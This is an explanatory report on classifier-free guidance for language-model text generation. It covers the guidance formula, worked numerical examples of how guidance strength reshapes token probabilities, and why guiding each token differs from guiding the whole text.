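# Classifier-free guidance in language models and the choice of guidance strength

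## How language models sample text, and where guidance came from

Classifier-free guidance makes a language model follow its prompt more closely during text generation, without changing the model. For each small piece of text, the software runs the model twice, once with the prompt and once either without it or with another prompt that describes what to avoid. It then compares the two sets of predictions and favours whatever the prompt made more likely. A number called the guidance strength sets how much it favours them. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the model generates text as usual, and above 1 the prompt counts for more than it does in the model's own predictions. The technique comes from image generation, and researchers brought it to text in 2023.

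### From scores to text

A language model works on tokens, the units of text in a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. The prompt is the text the model starts from, such as a question, an instruction or the opening of a story. Given the prompt and any text after it, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A logit can be any real number, and only the differences between logits matter.

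To turn logits into probabilities, the software raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. The software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

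Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the text so far is "The cat slept on the". The table shows made-up logits for the next token and the resulting probabilities. The middle column of probabilities is the ordinary case. The other two come from changing the temperature, which is explained next.

| Token | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 3 | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% |
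| floor | 2 | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| roof | 1 | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| moon | 0 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Entropy | | 0.66 bits | 1.37 bits | 1.80 bits |

The software divides every logit by a number called the temperature before computing the probabilities. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and shifts probability toward the likely tokens, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and flattens the distribution. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "sofa" approaches 1. Choosing the top token every time is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same text on every run.

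The last row of the table gives each distribution's entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p) over all the tokens, where p is a token's probability and also its weight in the average. The logarithm is large for unlikely tokens. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, the most that four tokens can have. If one token is certain, the entropy is 0. In real text, entropy changes from token to token. It is low after "The capital of France is" and much higher after "My favourite food is".

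Always taking the most likely continuation works badly for open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the start of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. They first used beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. The output soon got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university, partly because each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again.

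Drawing tokens at random from the full distribution had the opposite problem, producing an incoherent passage about Bolivian cattle. Holtzman and colleagues blame the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together have enough probability to be drawn fairly often. Once drawn, a bad token becomes part of the text the model uses to predict every later token.

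Their remedy, top-p or nucleus sampling, cuts off the tail. The software ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold p. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and draws a token from the set. In the example at temperature 1, with p set to 0.9, "sofa" and "floor" together reach only 88.1%, so the set also includes "roof" but not "moon". The set shrinks to a single token where the model is nearly certain and can grow to around a thousand where many continuations are plausible. Top-k sampling, an older alternative, keeps a fixed number of tokens at every step, which is too many in the first case and too few in the second.

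All of these controls adjust a single distribution, regardless of where its probabilities came from. Lowering the temperature makes "sofa" more likely whether the word fits the prompt or is simply common in text about cats. If the output doesn't follow the prompt closely enough, a lower temperature may well make the problem worse, because it also strengthens the model's general tendencies.

### When a prompt loses its hold

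Many chatbots run with a system prompt, a text at the start of the conversation that sets the model's role, its style or the rules it should follow. The operator of the service usually writes it. Operators rely on the model to follow the system prompt for the whole conversation, but the model can fail to do so in two ways.

Sometimes the output doesn't follow the prompt even at the start. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with GPT4All, a small, openly available assistant. The system prompt told it to respond enthusiastically, and the user asked about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Ordinary sampling produced a dry encyclopedic summary that was accurate enough but not enthusiastic. With a guidance strength of 5, the answer opened with "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and still explained the affair. This is a single example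 that the researchers chose themselves, but it clearly shows the kind of failure they had in mind. In their view, the failure occurs because ordinary sampling doesn't distinguish the prompt from the tokens generated after it, so nothing gives the prompt priority as the text grows.

The other failure is gradual. To test for it, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, wrote 100 system prompts with checkable demands, such as always replying in French. They then had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced the incoming message with a fixed probe question and used a short program to score the reply, for instance by computing the likelihood that it was in French. Averaged over 200 conversations, Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model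 moved steadily away from its system prompt within the eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it could only have picked up from the partner's replies. The researchers point out that a chatbot that has drifted from its safety instructions is easier to talk into breaking them.

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the two models tested, are old, but the problem has persisted to some degree. *Rhea* (2025) gives an example in which a user tells a model to begin every reply with the letter "o", and the model complies in its first reply but not in its second or third. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2026 work by Robinette and colleagues, which found that compliance with instructions falls systematically as conversations lengthen, across several model architectures. These papers don't establish how badly the strongest current models drift, and those models would probably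 do better than Llama 2 on a demand as simple as replying in French.

Why it happens is less certain. The usual explanation is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) gives the simplest version of the argument, in which a model spreads its attention evenly and the prompt's share shrinks in proportion to the length of the text. A prompt of 100 tokens would receive half the attention at 200 tokens and a tenth at 1,000. Li and colleagues found a different pattern in a smaller Llama 2 model. The share of attention going to the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next, so the arrival of someone else's text seems to matter more than length alone. They say that the two declines occur together and that the link between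 them is a hypothesis. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* reports a causal experiment that supports the link, but also warns that attention weights are a poor guide to how much information from the prompt gets through.

Guidance does not depend on the answer, because it leaves attention alone and works on the model's output.

### The origin in image generation

Guidance was first developed for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, wanted to trade some variety for better individual images, as rival image generators could already do. Their method, classifier guidance, uses a separate classifier trained to recognise what a noisy, half-finished image shows. At each step, the sampler uses the classifier to find which small changes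 to the image would make the wanted label more probable, and shifts the image in that direction.

To generate a chosen subject, such as corgis, a general image model needed a stronger nudge from the classifier than theory predicted. At the predicted strength of 1, the classifier gave the wanted labels a probability of about 50%, but the pictures did not look like what the labels named. At a strength of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the corgis were far more convincing, but the pictures were less varied. Recall, which measures how much of the range of real photographs the generated images cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

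Stronger guidance did not always give better results, either. Dhariwal and Nichol also guided a model that already took the label as an input, and scored it by FID, a distance between generated and real images on which lower is better. The model scored 10.94 without guidance, 4.59 with guidance equivalent to a strength of 2, and 9.11 at a strength of 11. Recall fell with each increase, from 0.63 to 0.52 to 0.32.

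Each project had to train its own separate classifier, because ready-made ones could not handle noisy images. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, first presented in short form at a 2021 workshop, Ho and Salimans (2022) also questioned whether guidance made the pictures any better. Following a classifier's signals resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image just enough to fool a classifier. Because the standard quality scores for generated images also rely on an image classifier, guidance might have been raising the scores without improving the pictures.

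Classifier-free guidance removes the classifier. During training, it randomly replaces the label with a blank marker, so that a single network learns to generate images both with and without a label. At each generation step, the network makes both predictions, and the method pushes the image away from the unlabelled prediction and towards the labelled one, further than the labelled prediction alone would. The difference between the two predictions replaces the classifier because it indicates what the label changes. Blanking the label 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and 50% worked worse, so the network needed to devote only a small part of its capacity to the unlabelled task. Generation is slower because the network runs twice at each step instead of once.

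Classifier-free guidance produced the same trade-off without a classifier, which addressed the concern that guidance worked by fooling classifiers. On small ImageNet pictures, FID was best at a strength of 1.1, slightly above ordinary sampling, and worsened steadily at higher strengths. The Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier can label the pictures with confidence, kept rising up to a strength of 5, the highest tested. The best setting therefore depended heavily on the measure. Ho and Salimans also noticed that strongly guided pictures had oversaturated colours, and they asked whether a loss of diversity is acceptable in deployed systems when some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

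For text-to-image models, *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes occasionally replacing the caption with an empty string during training. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) calls classifier-free guidance the standard way to improve the quality of such conditional models.

### The move to text

Sanchez and colleagues saw that a language model needs no special training for guidance. Its training text comes in pieces of limited length, which often begin partway through a document, so the model has learned to continue text without its beginning. The same model can therefore make predictions both with and without the prompt. The peer-reviewed version, *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, appeared in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and reports gains in question answering, reasoning, code generation and translation.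 *No Training, No Problem* offers a variant that matches standard guidance on image models without special training, so the contrast with images is a little less sharp than it was in 2023. Still, text was an easy place to try guidance because anyone who could run an open model and read its logits could add it.

In the enthusiastic chatbot example, the second run helps show which words the instruction makes more likely. An answer about Cambridge Analytica might begin with "The" or "Oh". "The" is a likely opening with or without the instruction to be enthusiastic, so guidance raises its score little, if at all. "Oh" is unlikely without the instruction and somewhat more likely with it, and guidance enlarges this difference. Lowering the temperature would instead make "The" even more likely.

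Guidance can only enlarge an existing difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. If a system prompt's influence has faded so far that these predictions are the same, no guidance strength will restore it.

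## The guidance formula and what each value of γ does

Guidance enlarges the difference between a token's probability with the prompt and its probability without it, measured as a ratio. The formula is derived from classifier guidance, using a few lines of algebra to eliminate the classifier.

### Deriving the formula

Write x for a possible next token and c for the prompt. The model's probability for x is p(x|c) when it sees the prompt and p(x) when it doesn't. The first is the prompted distribution, and the second is the simplest case of a subtracted distribution. Both also depend on the text generated so far, which the notation leaves out. Sanchez and colleagues start from the same target as classifier guidance:

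p(x) · p(c|x)^γ

The first factor is the probability of token x without the prompt. The second is the probability that the text began with this prompt, given that x comes next. The guidance strength γ sets how heavily the second factor counts. If the prompt asks for enthusiasm, "Oh" is better evidence of such a prompt than "The" is, so its second factor is larger.

Estimating p(c|x) directly would take a separate classifier. Bayes' rule, which turns a conditional probability around, gets it from the language model instead:

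p(c|x) = p(x|c) · p(c) / p(x)

The term p(c) is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels when the software rescales the results to add up to 1. Putting the rest into the target gives

p(x) · [p(x|c) / p(x)]^γ = p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ)

Dividing each token's value by the sum over the whole vocabulary gives the guided distribution. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* and note that the division is easy for a single token but much harder for a full sequence. The derivation therefore describes one draw of one token and does not automatically carry over to a finished output. In image generation, the full sampler does not draw from the guided distribution, according to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026).

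The fraction in square brackets is the likelihood ratio. It is 1 for a token whose probability the prompt leaves alone, above 1 for a token the prompt favours and below 1 for a token the prompt makes less likely. Moving one factor of p(x|c) to the front gives a third way to write the formula, which Ramanan and Rajagopalan (2026), in *Probability-Flow Distillation*, use for images:

p(x|c) · [p(x|c) / p(x)]^(γ−1)

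This version is the easiest to reason with. Guidance multiplies the model's ordinary probability for each token by that token's likelihood ratio raised to the power γ−1.

In practice the software works with logits, because taking logarithms turns the powers into multiplication:

guided logit = unprompted logit + γ · (prompted logit − unprompted logit)

The logarithm of the formula contains log-probabilities, which differ from logits by a constant. Within each run, this constant is the same for every token, so it cancels out of the probabilities. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) relies on this cancellation in a related decoding method. The software can then apply top-p sampling or any other ordinary sampling rule to the guided logits.

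### The ranges of γ

At γ = 0 the prompted logit drops out, so the model generates text as if it had no prompt. At γ = 1 the unprompted logit cancels out, which leaves ordinary sampling. Between these values, the prompt has some influence, but less than usual. *Cola2* (2026), a paper on a hybrid language model, describes guidance as attenuating the likelihood ratio when γ is below 1 and amplifying it when γ is above 1.

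The logit formula defines a straight line through the unprompted logits, at γ = 0, and the prompted logits, at γ = 1. A strength of 0.5 gives the point halfway between them, and a strength of 1.5 gives a point past the prompted logits by half the distance between the two. Sanchez and colleagues describe this as taking a step of size γ away from the unprompted prediction in the direction of the prompt.

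Up to γ = 1, the result interpolates between the model's learned predictions with and without the prompt. Above 1, the unprompted distribution gets a negative weight (at γ = 1.5, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5), so the result is an extrapolation and lies outside anything that training fitted to data. In the classifier form, γ = 1 gives p(x) · p(c|x), which is Bayes' rule with the prompt counted once as evidence. Setting γ = 2 counts it twice, as though a second, independent source had confirmed the prompt. Because no such source exists, the model becomes more confident about the prompt than its own probabilities justify. An operator may still want this if the model gives the prompt too little weight to begin with.

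### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. The prompt lowers the probability of A from 60% to 50% and of B from 34.99% to 34%. It triples the probability of C, from 5% to 15%, and raises that of D from 0.01% to 1%.

At γ = 2 the exponent γ−1 is 1, so the formula multiplies each prompted probability by its likelihood ratio. The products are 0.50 × 0.833 = 0.417 for A, 0.34 × 0.972 = 0.330 for B, 0.15 × 3 = 0.450 for C and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for D. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.197, gives the probabilities in the γ = 2 column.

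| Token | Likelihood ratio | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 60.0% | 55.9% | 50.0% | 39.6% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| B | 0.97 | 35.0% | 35.2% | 34.0% | 29.1% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| C | 3 | 5.0% | 8.8% | 15.0% | 22.6% | 20.5% | 1.3% |
| D | 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.7% | 45.5% | 98.0% |
| Entropy | | 1.19 bits | 1.32 bits | 1.51 bits | 1.84 bits | 1.85 bits | 0.16 bits |

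With the prompt, the model assigns D a probability of 1%. At γ = 1.5, D is still the least likely of the four continuations. It overtakes A at about γ = 1.82, and at γ = 3 it has almost all the probability. D wins despite its low probability with the prompt because its likelihood ratio is 100, and that ratio is so large mainly because D's probability without the prompt is close to zero.

The prompt triples C's probability, and guidance raises it further at first, but by γ = 2 it has started to fall. A small increase in γ raises a token's probability only while the logarithm of its ratio is above the average log ratio under the current guided distribution. Once D holds a large share of the probability, that average exceeds C's log ratio. Guidance can therefore suppress a token that the prompt clearly favours if another token has a higher ratio.

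Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens, and a small error in a tiny probability can change a ratio greatly. Machine translation researchers met this problem before anyone applied classifier-free guidance to text. *Context-aware Decoder for Neural Machine Translation using a Target-side Document-Level Language Model* (2020) added a likelihood-ratio term to a translation score to make each sentence fit the ones around it. The term improved results on tests of context but lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The ratio term sometimes grew so large that it outweighed the translation probability, since the logarithm of a probability near zero is a very large negative number. The paper addressed this by flattening both distributions with a temperature above 1 before taking the ratio. In the four-token example, a temperature of 2 would cut D's ratio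 from 100 to 9. A plausibility threshold is a cruder fix, which would remove D before guidance could raise its probability.

### Guidance and temperature

Unlike guidance, temperature can't reverse the order of two tokens, although both raise probabilities to a power and people sometimes treat strong guidance as a kind of low temperature. At temperature T, each prompted probability becomes p(x|c)^(1/T) before rescaling, which can widen or narrow the gap between two tokens. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 64.4%, 29.8%, 5.8% and 0.03%. At a temperature of 2, they are 39.8%, 32.8%, 21.8% and 5.6%. As the temperature rises further, D's probability approaches 25% but never overtakes the others.

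Guidance can reverse the order because it uses a second distribution. The odds of D against A start at 1 to 50. Each increase of 1 in γ multiplies these odds by 120, which is D's likelihood ratio divided by A's, so an increase of 1 is more than enough to make D more likely than A.

If the unprompted distribution gave every token the same probability, the likelihood ratio would be proportional to the prompted probability, and guidance at strength γ would be identical to sampling at temperature 1/γ. Changing the temperature is therefore equivalent to applying guidance with a uniform distribution as the baseline. Classifier-free guidance instead uses the model's predictions without the prompt, which still reflect what the model has learned about language.

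A sampler can use both guidance and temperature because they do different things. In *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023), for instance, the sampler combines the two sets of logits and then divides the result by a temperature.

Sanchez and colleagues compared the next-token distributions of Falcon-7B, an open model, with and without guidance on 32,902 examples from P3, a collection of tasks written as prompts. Guidance lowered the mean entropy from 5.4 to 4.7, as a lower temperature would. The top tokens stayed broadly the same, but their order changed somewhat. The researchers take this as evidence that guidance doesn't simply act as a temperature setting.

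Guidance lowers entropy on average, but not in every case. In the four-token example, it raises entropy from 1.51 bits to 1.85 at γ = 2 because it moves probability from the leading tokens to the weaker ones, making the distribution more even. The entropy collapses only after D has overtaken the other tokens. When the token the prompt favours most is already the most likely, guidance tends to concentrate the distribution from the start. An operator who monitors only entropy could therefore miss an unlikely token taking over, since the distribution at γ = 2 looks more even than usual.

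### What happens as γ grows

As γ rises, the likelihood ratio matters more relative to the prompted probability. In the limit, all the probability goes to the token with the highest ratio, however low its prompted probability. *MIRO* (2025), a paper on image generation, describes the same limit for its own form of guidance, with samples concentrating where the ratio is largest.

Some older text methods deliberately work at this limit. They score a continuation by log p(x|c) − log p(x) alone, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, called pointwise mutual information. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) recounts that researchers first proposed this score for chatbots that kept giving bland replies. A bland reply is likely after almost any message, so its ratio is close to 1 and it scores poorly.

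A token with a high likelihood ratio may still be a poor next word. Sanchez and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" and ranked the vocabulary by likelihood ratio at each step. The ranking often looks reasonable, with "dragon" and "Cathedral" near the top at various points and "1913" and "Queensland" near the bottom. But after the word "flew", the three highest-ranked tokens were "ukong", "skelet" and "rum". Very strong guidance would choose "ukong" instead of the actual next word, "over", which is ordinary after "flew" whatever the prompt.

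### Guidance as a trade-off

The formula also has a reading as the solution to an optimization problem, which makes the role of γ more precise. The problem uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution q has moved from another distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = the sum over all tokens of q(x) · log[q(x) / p(x)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes large when q gives a lot of probability to tokens that are unlikely under p.

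For any γ above 1, the guided distribution is the q that maximizes

(average of log[p(x|c) / p(x)] under q) − 1/(γ−1) · KL(q‖p(x|c))

The first term rewards tokens that the prompt makes more likely. The second penalises q for diverging from the model's ordinary prompted distribution, and γ sets the weight on that KL divergence. The weight is 2 at γ = 1.5, 1 at γ = 2 and 0.5 at γ = 3. As γ approaches 1, the weight goes to infinity and q has to stay at the prompted distribution.

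This follows from a general result stated in *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (2025). For any reward r and starting distribution q₀, the distribution that best trades off the average reward against 1/η times the KL divergence is q₀(x) · exp(η · r(x)), rescaled to add up to 1. If q₀ is the prompted distribution, r is the log likelihood ratio and η is γ−1, the exponential becomes the likelihood ratio to the power γ−1, and the result is the third form of the guidance formula.

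*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the one-line proof in general form. Multiplying the quantity to be maximized by γ−1 and collecting the logarithms gives log Z − KL(q‖guided distribution), where Z is the total before rescaling (2.197 in the example at γ = 2). Z doesn't depend on q, so this expression is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when q is the guided distribution.

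In the four-token example at γ = 2, with logarithms to base 2, the prompted distribution has a reward of 0.16 bits and no penalty. Putting all the probability on D gives a reward of 6.64 bits and an equal penalty, for a total of zero. The guided distribution has a reward of 3.29 and a penalty of 2.16, for a total of about 1.1, so D gets a large share of the probability but not all of it. At γ = 3 the penalty counts half as much. Always choosing D now scores 3.32 bits, against 3.34 for the guided distribution, so giving the other tokens any probability adds almost nothing to the score.

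Methods that train a language model on human preferences often solve a problem of the same form, maximizing a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Their reward represents human judgements of the output, while the reward in guidance is the model's own log likelihood ratio, which is high when a token is likely with the prompt and unlikely without it. A true answer and a cliché of the requested style can both score well. Only the penalty keeps the output plausible under the model, and raising γ weakens it.

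The use of a ratio also explains why D takes over so strongly. D's prompted probability is 100 times its unprompted one, but the difference between them is only 0.0099. *MCLR* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains image models to separate their classes more clearly, and proves that a suitably weighted version of its training objective leads to the same predictions as guidance. In the unweighted version, the ideal result adds a multiple of the difference p(x|c) − p(x) to the prompted probability and sets any negative values to zero. Applied to the four tokens with a multiple of 1, this would give A 40%, B 33%, C 25% and D 2%. Nobody seems to have argued that ratios produce better text than differences; ratios come from the Bayes' rule derivation and are simple to compute from logits.

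### Converting other notations

Papers on guidance mostly use the same mathematics, but they give the strength different names and start its scale at different points. A strength of 1 may mean ordinary sampling in one paper and doubled emphasis on the prompt in another.

The most common alternative to γ measures only the extra push beyond ordinary sampling, so 0 means no guidance. In *GATS*, Żołna, Cabi and colleagues (2024) call this λ and use λ = 0.5, equivalent to γ = 1.5, to make an agent follow its language instructions more closely. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses λ. Ho and Salimans called it w in their original paper on images, but in *Noise Your Prompt* (2026), which deals with diffusion language models, w is the same as γ, so w = 1 is ordinary sampling. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) uses γ for the extra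 push and 1+γ for the multiplier, so its γ = 1 is equivalent to γ = 2 in this report.

Context-aware decoding, a method for making a model rely on a supplied document, uses the same formula. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) multiply the ordinary prediction by the likelihood ratio raised to the power α. They use α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 when the document contradicts what the model learned in training, which correspond to γ = 1.5 and γ = 2.

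One form needs more care. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, compute the logits under a safe system prompt and subtract α times the logits under a harmful one. The two weights, 1 and −α, don't add up to 1 as they do in the guidance formula. Factoring out 1−α fixes this:

positive − α · negative = (1−α) · [γ · positive + (1−γ) · negative], with γ = 1/(1−α)

Multiplying logits by 1−α is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/(1−α), so when α is below 1, the method is guidance with a raised temperature. At α = 0.5, it is guidance at γ = 2 and a temperature of 2. With the prompted and unprompted distributions from the four-token example as the positive and negative ones, D would get 34.6%, compared with 45.5% from guidance alone. The temperature doesn't affect greedy decoding, which the pseudocode from Zhong and colleagues uses.

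In the table, P stands for the prompted logits and S for the subtracted logits.

| Form of the guided logits | Where it appears | Guidance strength γ |
|---|---|---|
| S + γ(P − S) | Sanchez and colleagues; as w in *Noise Your Prompt* | The same number |
| P + λ(P − S) | Żołna and colleagues; *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* | 1 + λ |
| (1 + w)P − wS | Ho and Salimans | 1 + w |
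| (1 + α)P − αS | Shi and colleagues | 1 + α |
| S + (1 + γ)(P − S) | *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* | 1 + that paper's γ |
| P − αS, with α below 1 | Zhong and colleagues | 1/(1 − α), at temperature 1/(1 − α) |

The last row is the most likely to mislead, because equal steps in α correspond to very unequal steps in γ. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 takes γ from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 takes γ from 5 to 10. At α = 1 the method scores tokens by their likelihood ratio alone, and values of α above 1 don't correspond to any guidance strength.

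## Guiding each token is not the same as guiding the whole text

The guidance formula reweights one token at a time, but an operator cares about the finished text. Sanchez and colleagues want a whole text w to appear with a probability proportional to P(w|c)^γ · P(w)^(1−γ), where P(w|c) is the model's probability for the entire text given the prompt and P(w) is its probability without the prompt. They write that drawing each token from its guided distribution achieves this, but in general that procedure samples from a different distribution. The error doesn't affect their experiments, which measured the results of the token-by-token rule itself.

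### The missing normalizer

A model's probability for a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the whole-text weight also splits into one factor per token:

P(w|c)^γ · P(w)^(1−γ) = the product, over all positions, of p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ)

Token-wise guidance uses the same factors. At each position, however, the software also divides by Z, the total before rescaling. For a text of n tokens, this gives

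probability under token-wise guidance = whole-text weight / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

Each Z depends on the prompted and unprompted distributions at its position, and these depend on the text so far, so two texts will usually have different products of normalizers. If the product were the same for every text, it would cancel out and Sanchez and colleagues would be right. *Cola2* also warns that applying the formula at each step doesn't guarantee that the complete output follows the corresponding distribution. Masked diffusion language models raise a similar issue, since the guidance rule in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) also has a separate normalizer for each token.

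The size of Z depends on how much the prompt matters at that position. The Rényi divergence of order γ measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q:

R_γ(p‖q) = 1/(γ−1) · log [the sum over all tokens of p(x)^γ · q(x)^(1−γ)]

Like the KL divergence, which it approaches as γ approaches 1, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If p is the prompted distribution and q the unprompted one, the sum in square brackets is Z. Therefore

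log Z = (γ−1) · R_γ(prompted‖unprompted)

When γ is above 1, Z equals 1 at positions where the prompt makes no difference and exceeds 1 everywhere else. Token-wise guidance gives less weight than whole-text guidance does to texts that pass through positions where the prompt matters a lot.

The Rényi divergence is also the best possible score in the previous section's trade-off between reward and penalty. In the four-token example at γ = 2, it is about 1.1 bits. Token-wise guidance optimizes this trade-off at each position separately, while whole-text guidance also accounts for how each token affects the scores achievable later.

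### A two-token example

Suppose a text has only two tokens. The first is A or B, and the second is "yes" or "no". Without the prompt, each option has a probability of 50% at both steps. The prompt changes the probabilities only after B, where it raises "yes" to 90% and lowers "no" to 10%.

At the first token, the two distributions are identical, so token-wise guidance changes nothing and picks B half the time at any strength. After A, they are also identical, so Z is 1. After B at γ = 2, Z is 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64. Whole-text guidance includes this factor, so it picks B with probability 1.64/2.64, or 62%.

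| Text | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Token-wise guidance, γ = 2 | Whole-text guidance, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes | 25% | 25% | 25% | 18.9% |
| A no | 25% | 25% | 25% | 18.9% |
| B yes | 25% | 45% | 49.4% | 61.4% |
| B no | 25% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Both methods give "yes" a probability of 98.8% after B. They differ only in how often they start with B, and the gap widens as guidance strength increases. Whole-text guidance starts with B 75% of the time at γ = 3 and 90% of the time at γ = 5, while token-wise guidance stays at 50%.

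Picking the first token correctly requires adding up the weights of every continuation that could follow it. This is easy with two tokens, but a vocabulary of 50,000 already allows 2.5 billion two-token continuations.

### The mismatch in real text

A small GPT-2 experiment in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can matter. Chan, Liu and colleagues looked for people who were both physicists and authors by multiplying the model's predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions and scored each in two ways. One score multiplied the two distributions token by token, rescaling at every step, and the other multiplied the probabilities of the complete texts.

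The token-wise score gave too much weight to completions like "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Words such as "a" are plausible openings after either prompt, so they score well at the first step even if the full sentence is a poor answer to both. Chan and colleagues also scored the same completions with a single prompt asking for a physicist and author. The whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.958 with these scores, while the token-wise scores had a correlation of 0.090, which was not statistically significant.

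Both exponents were positive here, whereas guidance with γ above 1 makes one of them negative. With positive exponents like these, Z is at most 1, and dividing by it hides how much the predictions from the two prompts differ. With γ above 1, the division hides how much the prompt changes the predictions. The errors differ in direction, but both come from rescaling at every step.

Guided image models also miss their stated target, for a related reason. The formula multiplies distributions over noisy images, but adding noise to a product of distributions doesn't give the product of the noisy ones. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows this in a case simple enough to solve exactly, a bell curve whose variance is 2 without the label and 1 with it. At γ = 3 the target has a variance of 0.5, but one standard sampler produces about 0.39 and another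 0.25. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) identifies the missing term as the gradient of (γ−1) times a Rényi divergence, the counterpart of log Z in text. In another solvable case, *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* finds that guidance exaggerates the features of a class and, to a limited degree, draws samples towards a single point, which reduces their diversity.

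### Correcting the mismatch with particles

Sequential Monte Carlo is a general method for sampling from a distribution that is too expensive to compute directly. It generates several texts in parallel, called particles, and keeps a weight for each. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains the weight as a correction for having drawn the particle from the wrong distribution. Applied to guidance, the method would work as follows:

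1. Start several copies of the text, each with a weight of 1.
2. Extend each copy by one token drawn from its guided distribution, and multiply its weight by the Z at that position.
3. If a few copies hold most of the total weight, draw a new set of copies in proportion to the weights, then make the weights equal again. Heavy copies multiply and light ones tend to disappear.
4. When all the texts are complete, pick one with a probability proportional to its weight.

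The weights restore the normalizers that token-wise guidance divided out. With 1,000 particles in the two-token example, about 500 would start with A and 500 with B. At γ = 2, the second step gives the A group a total weight of 500 and the B group 820, so B's share is 62%, which matches whole-text guidance. The result is approximate with a finite number of particles, but it approaches the whole-text distribution as the number grows.

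Computing Z takes almost no extra work, since the software already has both sets of predictions. The calculation must use log-probabilities rather than logits, because the constant that separates the two doesn't cancel in a comparison between particles. Most of the computation goes into running the model on every particle. Chan and colleagues measured the time to generate a structured data record with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Ordinary sampling took 0.33 seconds, and token-wise combination of two prompts took 1.93 seconds. Sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with 10 particles and 19.54 seconds with 75.

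The benefit was modest in their accuracy tests, which combined two prompts for the same task in a product with equal positive exponents. On a word-sorting task, Microsoft's Phi-4 reached 26.2% with its better prompt alone, 26.2% with the token-wise product and 28.5% with 10 particles, but the confidence intervals of the last two results overlap slightly. For products, accuracy tended to rise over the first few particles and changed little beyond 10. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the method did not beat the better prompt for any of the three models.

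In tests of a related method that combines the prompts by taking the smaller of the two probabilities, turning off resampling (step 3) changed accuracy by less than a point, so most of the gain came from the weights. This suggests a simpler version for guidance, in which the software generates ten texts with the usual token-wise method and chooses one by comparing the products of their normalizers.

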